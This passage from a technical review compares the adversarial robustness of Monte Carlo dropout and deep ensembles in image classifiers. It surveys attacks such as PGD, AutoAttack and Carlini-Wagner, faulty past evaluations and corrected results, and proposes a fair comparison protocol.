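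The defender can average the raw scores, or logits, instead of the probabilities, and the two rules can give different labels. With two classes, suppose three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.53, so the predicted class is correct. Averaging the logits and converting back to a probability gives 0.20, so the predicted class is wrong, because one extremely confident member outweighs the other two. A comparison should use the same rule for both methods, and the attack should target the rule the defender uses.

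Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can also fail on overconfident networks, even though they may be easy to fool. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

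Croce and Hein proposed a loss that such rescaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For an averaged model, an attacker can use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits, which keeps the defender's averaging rule. Averaging the members' own logits is simpler but doesn't always help. Däubener and Fischer found that it improved the attack on only one of two random networks with very confident outputs.

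The attacker must decide whether to draw new dropout masks at each step. An attack on a small fixed set of masks can overfit to that set and fail on others. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in the original evaluation of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. They broke the defence by drawing new transformations at each step.

A defender could also fix the masks permanently. MC dropout would then become a deterministic ensemble whose members share weights, and a white-box attacker could compute its exact gradient. Testing the same model with fixed and with redrawn masks helps show how much of its apparent robustness comes from noise.

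### Scoring a classifier that changes its answer

A given perturbation either fools a deep ensemble or doesn't, but it fools MC dropout with some probability, so the score for MC dropout depends on how the tester counts successes.

Suppose a perturbed image fools the model with probability 0.2 on each independent try. A tester who submits it once will record a success 20% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times and needs only one success will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. If all ten tries must succeed, the probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Athalye and colleagues applied this last rule to some of their attacks to show that they had not relied on lucky draws. The rule is strict when used to show that a defence is broken, but a defender who used it would greatly overstate robustness.

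An average over images can hide the same difference. A 20% success rate may mean that every image fools the model one time in five, or that a fifth of the images fool it every time and the rest never do. With ten tries per image, the success rate rises to 89% in the first case but stays at 20% in the second. The tester therefore needs to record a success rate for each image.

MC dropout normally averages T passes before giving a label, which reduces the variation between tries. As an approximation, suppose the correct label's lead varies normally from pass to pass. Averaging T passes leaves the mean lead unchanged and divides its standard deviation by √T. The table covers two perturbed images, one that fools a single pass 20% of the time and one that fools it 60% of the time.

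| Passes averaged, T | First image, one try | First image, at least once in ten | Second image, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 26% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 87% |

Averaging over passes makes the model classify the first image correctly more often and the second incorrectly more often. Over a whole test set these gains and losses can cancel out, which fits Däubener and Fischer's finding that extra passes left average robust accuracy unchanged. Extra passes do protect against an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image, or whose target is a camera that classifies many frames, but a test that queries each image only once would miss that benefit.

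### AutoAttack and its randomised version

To make tests comparable, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of APGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of the DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

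Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. They almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10%.

AutoAttack has a separate setting for randomised models, which the tester has to select. It runs only the two APGD attacks and averages 20 draws per gradient. According to the AutoAttack documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable, including one for randomness in the model's output. *Less is more* notes that researchers had not studied in detail how much EOT contributes to AutoAttack's results.

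Dropout also makes APGD less reliable, because APGD compares loss values to decide when to shorten its steps and which point to keep, and dropout makes those values noisy. APGD may keep a point whose loss was high only because of the dropout masks sampled. EOT reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, accepts only models with a fully deterministic forward pass, according to the copy of its rules on Ecosyste.ms. This excludes MC dropout with redrawn masks, though a deep ensemble could qualify, so the leaderboard doesn't settle the comparison.

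### Signs that an attack has stopped short

Robust accuracy from any attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence has hidden its gradients from the attack without becoming more robust:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the gradients, does better than a white-box attack.
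- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A tester who finds any of these should improve the attack. Real robustness and hidden gradients can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy but only fair black-box accuracy as a sign of both.

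Even if none of the five signs appears, an attack may not have worked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise, although it doesn't cover every case of hidden gradients. For MC dropout, a more direct check is to plot robust accuracy against the number of steps and the number of draws, increasing both until the curves flatten.

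How long an attack needs to run depends on the norm, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They tested 30 robust models with sets of attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. For one CIFAR-10 network under an L1 budget of 12 (L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes), robust accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.9% and then 4.4% as the query limit rose. Under the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy barely changed, at 57.5%, 57.5% and 57.4%.

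Under L∞, AutoAttack was stronger than the 12,000-query set by an average of 0.2 percentage points over the 13 models that had not been used to choose the attacks. Under L2, it was weaker by an average of 1.5 points. One ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the 12,000-query set.

The perturbation budget also affected how models ranked. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. A comparison of dropout and ensembles at one budget could therefore favour a method that would lose at another.

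Their attacks all rely on gradients, and they caution that the results aren't reliable for defences that hide gradients. Their query counts also need converting for averaged models. If each forward or backward pass through one network counts as a query, 12,000 queries allow 1,200 steps against a five-member ensemble and 300 against MC dropout with 20 draws per step.

### A protocol for comparing the two

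A fair comparison of MC dropout and deep ensembles would follow these steps:

1. Use the same architecture, data and training recipe for both, including the same adversarial training, if any. Include a single network with dropout off as a baseline.
2. Report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy.
3. Compare the methods with equal passes, for example five dropout passes against five ensemble members. Then increase the dropout passes to see whether they add anything.
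4. Compare them separately with equal memory, for example one full-size dropout network against five smaller networks with the same total number of weights.
5. Run adaptive attacks on both averages, with cross-entropy and with a loss that saturation can't hide. Against dropout, use EOT with new masks at each step, and also attack the network with dropout off. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attack must lower the measured uncertainty too.
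6. Add transfer attacks from independently trained networks and from each defence to the other. For each image, keep the attack that works best, and use several perturbation budgets.
7. Score the dropout model on new masks. Report its success rate per query and the share of images that fool it at least once in ten tries.
8. Repeat the training from several random seeds and give confidence intervals. With 1,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 45%, the choice of images alone gives a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points, and 10,000 images reduce it to about ±1. Variation between training runs comes on top of that. Three independent repetitions take three training runs for MC dropout and fifteen for a five-member ensemble.

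## How well does dropout at test time withstand attack?

Dropout at test time gives an ordinarily trained network little or no protection once the attacker takes the random masks into account. Several papers between 2017 and 2020 reported large gains, but later tests overturned some of them, and others rest on attacks too weak to support them. Dropout held up best as a way to detect adversarial examples. Attackers needed larger perturbations to evade a detector based on dropout, although on colour photographs these were still too small to see.

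### The dropout-variance detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used dropout to raise an alarm. Like Smith and Gal a year later, they expected sub-networks to disagree more about adversarial images than about natural ones. Their detector runs an image through the network T = 50 times, with a new mask each time, and computes

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ pₜ‖²

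Here pₜ is the list of class probabilities from pass t. U is the variance of each class's probability across passes, summed over the classes. The detector flags any image whose U exceeds a threshold.

Feinman and colleagues first checked how often an attack raised U above its value for the original image. They used FGSM, the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few influential pixels. They also ran two versions of iterated FGSM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point.

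| Attack | MNIST images with higher U | CIFAR-10 images with higher U |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, continued well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The third row shows a serious weakness. When the attack pushed a CIFAR-10 image far enough past the decision boundary, the sub-networks nearly always agreed with each other more than they had on the original image. No measure of disagreement can catch an attack that makes the sub-networks confidently wrong together, and this one did so without any knowledge of the detector.

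Feinman and colleagues addressed this gap with a second signal. They estimated how close an image's last-hidden-layer values were to those of training images with the predicted label. This closeness, measured as a density, fell for 98.8% of the same CIFAR-10 images. A detector that combined the two signals had an area under the ROC curve of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. This area is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so guessing would give 50%.

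### Carlini and Wagner's attack on the detector

Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including this one. They used 30 passes and found that the number made little difference above 20. With a threshold of 0.02, the dropout detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. When they used their own stronger attack without adapting it to the detector, the detector caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The density signal failed on CIFAR-10, where their adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time.

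Carlini and Wagner then attacked the dropout detector directly. Their first attempt treated "adversarial" as an extra class and searched for an image that the combined system would assign to the attacker's chosen class. It mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They attributed the failure to the loss function. The uncertainty measure U depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance U against the size of the perturbation.

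Their second attempt left U out of the loss altogether. They sampled K sub-networks and added up the attack's usual loss over all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Zⱼ holds the logits of sub-network j, t is the attacker's target class, and κ is a confidence margin. The term for a sub-network stops changing once its logit for t exceeds all its other logits by κ, so the search concentrates on the sub-networks that have not reached that margin. If every sampled sub-network predicts t, new dropout masks will probably give t too, and the variance stays low even though the attack does not minimise it directly. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a different detector, restates that result as a 2% detection rate on CIFAR-10.

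### What the larger perturbation shows

To evade dropout, the attack had to change the images more than before. On MNIST, the mean L2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. Evading the density signal on MNIST required a slightly larger perturbation, 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the mean perturbation needed to evade dropout rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner still describe as imperceptible. If pixel values run from zero to one and the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 size of 1.1 changes each value by about five brightness steps out of 255, compared with about one step before.

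An attacker with a tight L2 budget would therefore have found this system harder to beat than an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They explained that the attacker has to find a perturbation that works whatever the dropout masks are, which is much like finding one that transfers to an unseen network. On CIFAR-10, transferable perturbations were already about four times as large as ordinary ones. On MNIST, 90% of the perturbations also fooled a dropout network trained on different data, so keeping the weights secret would have added little protection.

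However, the fivefold increase is easy to overinterpret. It applies to an attacker who must both change the label and keep the variance low, and changing the label alone may take a smaller perturbation. It is also a mean over images, so it doesn't give the robust accuracy at any particular budget. The measured perturbation is an upper limit on what the attack requires, because a better search might find a smaller one. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in L∞ allows perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1.74, so a change of 1.1 is not large by the field's standards.

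### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a 2018 defence, was claimed to help a network keep its labels correct under attack. It switches off units at random in a trained network, but is more likely to keep units with large outputs. For each layer, it draws r units with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to the size of its output, and drops every unit it never drew. A unit with selection probability p therefore survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. The SAP paper recommends setting r to the number of units in the layer and averaging the outputs of many passes.

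Dhillon and colleagues had tested stochastic activation pruning (SAP) only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with gradients averaged over ten random draws and reported that CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

That result was wrong for SAP, although its conclusion still held. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the 2018 attack had run against a faulty copy of the defence. The copy classified each image with a single pass, and without averaging it had to double r to keep clean accuracy near 83%, which made the defence much less random. For a unit of average output in a wide layer, doubling r cuts the chance of being dropped from about 37% to about 14%.

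With r restored and outputs averaged over 100 passes, the original attack no longer worked. Even after more than 10,000 steps, its targeted success rate stayed below 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. So the finding that ten draws give useful gradients holds for the weakened copy, not for SAP itself.

Dhillon and Carlini then found a sign of hidden gradients when a simple transfer attack beat the white-box one. Perturbations computed on the original network, without pruning, reached the attacker's target on SAP 70% of the time. This result suggested a new attack, which runs the forward pass with units dropped, to measure the loss of the real defence, but computes the gradient as if none had been dropped. The new attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

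This matters for MC dropout because it works in almost the same way as SAP. Both add noise to a trained network, and the noisy network behaves, on average, much like the original. A test of MC dropout that uses only EOT with a few draws could therefore fail in the same way the 2018 attack failed against a correct implementation of SAP.

### Defensive Dropout

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, reported the most striking figures for dropout itself. Their method separates the dropout rate used in training from the rate used at test time. It works as follows:

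1. Train the network with several dropout rates between 0.3 and 0.7 and keep the one with the best clean accuracy.
2. Set the test-time rate to zero and decide how much clean accuracy to give up.
3. Raise the test-time rate in small steps. At each step, generate adversarial examples against the model and measure clean accuracy and attack success.
4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by the permitted amount.

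Wang and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed and applied dropout only to the first fully connected layer, which has 200 units in the MNIST network and 256 in the CIFAR-10 network. They classified each image with one random sub-network, so their method is not full MC dropout, which averages over many.

On MNIST, with dropout rates of 0.3 in training and 0.5 at test time, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 100% to 13.89%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, with both rates at 0.7, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%. SAP, in Wang and colleagues' own implementation, reduced it only to 77.78% at a similar clean accuracy.

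They attribute the gain to the variance of the gradients. For one CIFAR-10 image, they sampled 50 gradients at each test-time dropout rate and plotted five of the 3,072 components. The distributions widened as the rate rose, and they were much wider than SAP's. They argue that a gradient is harder for the attacker to follow when it varies more from mask to mask.

That describes noise in the attack, which an attacker can average away. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the weights and dropout rates, and the attacker computed gradients on sampled sub-networks, but they describe no averaging over masks within a step. The search was also short, with ten rounds of 100 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps when comparing versions of the attack. Unless the attacker requires a confidence margin, the search settles on an image barely past the decision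 boundary of the sub-networks it sampled, and a new mask can undo the attack by moving that boundary slightly.

The published figures suggest the attack fell short. The next table gives success rates on MNIST at three dropout rates at test time. The dropout rate in training was 0.7 for the first two attacks and 0.3 for the third.

| Attack | Dropout off | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.74% | 21.89% | 19.56% |
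| JSMA | 90.67% | 60.56% | 35.67% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 24.66% | 13.89% |

With dropout off, the Carlini-Wagner attack is clearly the strongest of the three. At a dropout rate of 0.5 it is the weakest, behind even one-step FGSM. The different training rates may account for part of this, but a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one is a standard sign of hidden gradients. Another is the failure of an attack that has no fixed limit on perturbation size. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, so a success rate of 13.89% mostly means that the search failed. It is also hard to believe that switching off a tenth of the units in one layer makes three-quarters of the images robust to perturbations of any size.

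The obvious test for this defence was Carlini and Wagner's attack from the previous year, which sums its loss over many sub-networks. It had already fooled a dropout network 98% of the time while evading a detector. Popovic and colleagues attribute much of the robustness reported for noise-based defences in general to hidden gradients, and the 13.89% is consistent with that explanation. The figure shouldn't be read as the robustness of dropout, because it comes from a single noisy attack.

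### A 2020 comparison on MNIST

*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) compared several defences on MNIST and recommended dropout at test time for phones, watches and other small devices. The network used dropout in three layers, at rates of 45%, 3% and 7.5%.

| | Ordinary network | Dropout at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98% | 96% |
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.1 | 23% | 79% |
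| PGD, budgets 0.1 and 0.3 | 20% | 62.5% |

Goel doesn't say whether the attack averaged over masks, or whether dropout was on during the attack. If it was off, these are transfer results. Goel also says dropout is only negligibly slower than the ordinary network, which suggests a single pass per image.

Goel's PGD attack looks weak, because even the network with no defence kept 20% accuracy. In *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3 left an undefended MNIST network with 1.1%. Goel's figure pools two budgets, which may explain some of the gap. Goel also chose the dropout rates that gave the best average of clean and adversarial accuracy on test images, so the final scores probably overstate how well the defence works. Accuracy with the defence fell from 79% to 62.5% under a slightly better attack, which suggests that a stronger one might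 lower it further.

### Does Bayesian averaging cancel the gradient?

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect that averaging would help. Natural images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of possible inputs. Training data determine how a network should behave on the sheet, but not off it, so networks that fit the data equally well can have off-sheet gradients in opposite directions. If one network's output rises by 3 per unit of distance and another's falls by 3, an attacker can exploit either one alone, but their average has no slope. With unlimited data and an average over all plausible weights in their correct proportions, the off-sheet gradients cancel completely. Moving along the sheet doesn't help the attacker either, because the model has learned the right answers there.

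In the earlier linear illustration, this is the case where the cosine between members is r = 0 and the number of members grows without limit, so the averaged gradient shrinks to zero.

Dropout doesn't meet these conditions. Its sub-networks are all variations on one set of trained weights, so there is no reason to expect one to slope up where another slopes down. Their average gradient should be close to the gradient of the same network with dropout off, which isn't zero in an ordinary network. The repaired attack on SAP relied on this closeness. The cancellation argument also covers only points on the sheet, and PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, which is already off the sheet.

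Feng and colleagues accept the theory in its infinite-data limit but dispute the experimental evidence that Carbone and colleagues offered for real networks.

### The errors in earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind four papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks. Carbone and colleagues, and a 2022 follow-up by Bortolussi and colleagues, had reported that Bayesian networks on MNIST kept over 93% accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Feng and colleagues found three faults in the attack:

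- It averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction.
- Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to exactly zero for many images.
- The code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and a second application flattens them. With ten classes, it turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the attack follows the gradient of a distorted loss.

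The next table compares the reported robust accuracies with those that Feng and colleagues measured after correcting the faults. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights that approach the exact Bayesian answer, but it requires so much computation that it is limited to small networks. Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) fits a separate bell curve to each weight.

| Method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
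|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| PSVI | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| PSVI | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

A third paper, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), added a term to the training loss to make Bayesian networks more robust. Its attack computed each gradient on one randomly chosen network. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 3.64% with the original attack and 0.04% with the corrected one.

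The fourth was Smith and Gal's 2018 study of uncertainty, which used MC dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax there too. They also found that information about the other images in a test batch leaked into each prediction, and that the code cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly. After they fixed these errors, rejecting uncertain images was no better at removing adversarial examples than rejecting images at random.

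### MC dropout under a corrected attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, PSVI, MC dropout and function-space variational inference, a newer method that models uncertainty about the network's outputs instead of its weights. They averaged 100 samples for each prediction. The attacker used FGSM or 40 steps of PGD, averaging the predictions of ten samples at each step before computing the loss. The table compares MC dropout with an ordinary single network of the same design. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

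| Data and network | L∞ budget | FGSM, dropout | FGSM, single | PGD, dropout | PGD, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 0.3 | 10.19% | 37.18% | 0.52% | 1.10% |
| FashionMNIST, four-layer network | 0.1 | 18.45% | 34.73% | 5.37% | 8.02% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 7.58% | 11.12% | 4.40% | 4.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 26.45% | 23.95% | 4.23% | 4.74% |

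Under PGD, dropout was slightly less accurate than a single network in all four rows, and every accuracy was below the 10% expected from random guessing. On clean images, the two were within one percentage point. The other Bayesian methods failed in the same way. Even HMC, the closest of the four to the average in Carbone and colleagues' theory, was only 0.57% accurate on MNIST.

These budgets are large enough to defeat any ordinary network, so a modest benefit from dropout might not show up. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller budgets and again found no significant difference between the Bayesian networks and the single ones. Ten samples per step is few for EOT, but a stronger attack could only have lowered the dropout scores further. The experiments used ordinary training, so they don't show whether dropout adds anything to an adversarially trained network.

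### The alarm under the same attack

Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could identify the attacked images. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first, and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected all the clean images first 12.5%.

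One of their attacks, PGD+, targets the detector as well. It spends 40 steps changing the label and another 40 lowering the uncertainty, within the same budget. These are the scores for MC dropout:

| Data | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| FashionMNIST | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |

Dropout uncertainty detects FGSM attacks well, which helps to explain why early papers that relied on weak attacks were so positive. Against PGD it is worse than useless, because uncertainty is lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the clean ones are rejected first. This PGD attack was designed only to change the label, but pushing an image well past the decision boundary was enough to make the sub-networks agree, as in Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results from 2017.

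This experiment used predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in measuring disagreement between the dropout samples instead, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated one such measure, the variance, by attacking it directly.

An attacker can also lower a model's uncertainty about inputs it was never meant to handle. In their last experiment, Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, for which no CIFAR-10 label is correct, and again rejected the most uncertain images first. MC dropout scored 77.51% without an attack and 15.31% when PGD altered the house numbers to lower their uncertainty. Under attack, the model was therefore rejecting nearly all the genuine CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

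## How well do deep ensembles withstand attack?

An ordinary deep ensemble is about as easy to fool as a single network if the attack runs long enough. In one test on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a two-member ensemble dropped from 38% to 2% when the attack was extended from 20 steps to 500. Several papers report higher figures for ensembles whose members were trained to have different weaknesses, but mostly under short attacks or transfer attacks. Adversarially trained ensembles do withstand long attacks, and averaging then adds a few percentage points to the robust accuracy of a single network.

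### Plain ensembles as the only defence

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed averaging the outputs of several networks as a complete defence. They trained ten convolutional networks on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, and averaged the probabilities within each group. In the basic version, the members differed only in their random starting weights. Three other versions also used slightly different architectures, bagging, or noise added to the training images.

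They attacked each ensemble with FGSM and with eight steps of iterated FGSM, which repeats a small FGSM step, starting from the original image. They computed the gradient either from a single member, so the attack had to transfer to the other nine, or by averaging the gradients of all ten members' losses. The table gives robust accuracy for the basic version.

| Data, attack and L∞ budget | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, averaged gradient |
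|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 37.91% | 61.00% | 45.17% |
| MNIST, eight steps, 0.2 | 9.06% | 65.18% | 88.75% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.03 | 17.78% | 45.38% | 33.02% |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps, 0.02 | 11.92% | 52.32% | 68.26% |

An attack that uses all ten members should be stronger than one that uses a single member. This was true with FGSM, but with eight steps the ten-member attack was much weaker than the single-member attack, which means that its search was failing. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients lead towards different local maxima and block each other.

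With their step size, such blocking would have weakened the attack considerably. On CIFAR-10, eight steps of 0.0025 add up to exactly the budget of 0.02, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all eight steps move it in the same direction. One step in the wrong direction leaves it at three-quarters of the budget.

Another fault was that the averaged gradient came from the members' separate losses instead of the loss of their averaged prediction. Much of the attack was therefore directed at members it had already fooled. Feng and colleagues later found the same fault in evaluations of Bayesian networks.

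These problems make the 68.26% and 88.75% figures unusable as estimates of robustness and undermine the ranking of the four versions. Under the eight-step attack with averaged gradients on CIFAR-10, bagging scored 71.66% and training on noisy images scored 72.77%, while varying the architecture (67.68%) was no better than varying the starting weights alone. The noise also raised the robust accuracy of single networks from 11.92% to 30.76%, so averaging doesn't fully explain that version's score.

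Strauss and colleagues concluded that ensembles beat adversarial training. Their bagged CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 71.66% under the eight-step attack, compared with 31.07% for a single network trained on FGSM examples, but longer attacks reversed that result.

### What longer attacks do to a plain ensemble

Papers that propose a new ensemble defence usually include an undefended ensemble for comparison, and those results are the best evidence on plain averaging. The table below lists them from three papers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* used small ResNet-20 networks. Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, used larger ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*,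 used wide residual networks, which are much larger still. All the attacks are white-box PGD. An L∞ budget of 0.02 is about 5 brightness steps out of 255.

| Source | Data | Members | PGD steps | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 23.4% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 37.4% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 10 | 0.02 | 6.6% |
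| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 3 | 10 | 0.02 | 2.88% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 2.83% |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 10 | 0.02 | 5.30% |
| Grefenstette and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 8/255 | 38% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 500 | 8/255 | 2% |

The last two rows describe the same trained ensemble of two networks. After 20 attack steps, it looked far better than a single network, which scored 9%. After 500 steps, the ensemble scored 2% and the single network 4%, so the whole apparent benefit of averaging came from stopping the attack early. Under 500 steps of iterated FGSM, the ensemble was again slightly worse, scoring 13% against the single network's 16%.

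Grefenstette and colleagues also attacked the two-network ensemble with perturbations computed on two other networks, without using the ensemble's weights. The ensemble kept only 22% accuracy against these, compared with 38% against the 20-step white-box attack, so the white-box attack had missed perturbations that would have fooled the ensemble.

Overconfident members may have hindered the attack, because they leave PGD little gradient to follow. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore ran separate attacks on their best ensemble, using logits instead of probabilities. These attacks are described below.

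In one comparison, five networks scored 37.4%, up from 23.4% with three, against an attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and only ten steps. Huang and colleagues found no such gain on CIFAR-100, where three networks scored 18.38% at the same budget and five scored 18.04%.

An attacker doesn't even need the ensemble's weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained two five-member ResNet-20 ensembles on the same CIFAR-10 data, attacked one, and tested the perturbations on the other. Ten steps of iterated FGSM at a budget of 0.03 cut the second ensemble's accuracy from 88.9% to 8.6%. The two ensembles evidently had much the same weaknesses, despite being trained separately.

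### Making the members disagree about wrong labels

If independent training leaves the members too similar, a developer can train them together and add a term to the loss that rewards differences. Adaptive diversity promotion (ADP), the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, applies this to the probabilities that members give to the wrong labels. The developer subtracts the following quantity from the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses:

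ADP = α · H(p̄) + β · log det(QᵀQ)

H(p̄) is the predictive entropy. Q has one column for each member, containing its probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant measures how much these columns differ in direction. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their columns, so it is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when they are the same.

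With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong labels of its own. For an image of a dog, one member might put its leftover probability on car, frog and ship, and another on plane, truck and cat. All the members still predict "dog", so accuracy on clean images doesn't fall, but a perturbation that pushes one member towards "cat" should have less effect on the others.

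The diversity term can't work without the entropy term, because cross-entropy pushes each member to put all its probability on the right label, leaving none for the wrong ones. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels. With the published setting of α = 2, the paper's formula for the ideal solution gives the right label a probability of only about 0.59.

The next table gives the reported accuracy of three-member CIFAR-10 ensembles. PGD and iterated FGSM each took ten steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 1,000 steps and had no fixed perturbation budget, but its constant c, which weights misclassification against perturbation size, was set to 0.1.

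| Attack | Plain ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.22% | 93.26% | 93.44% |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Iterated FGSM, 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
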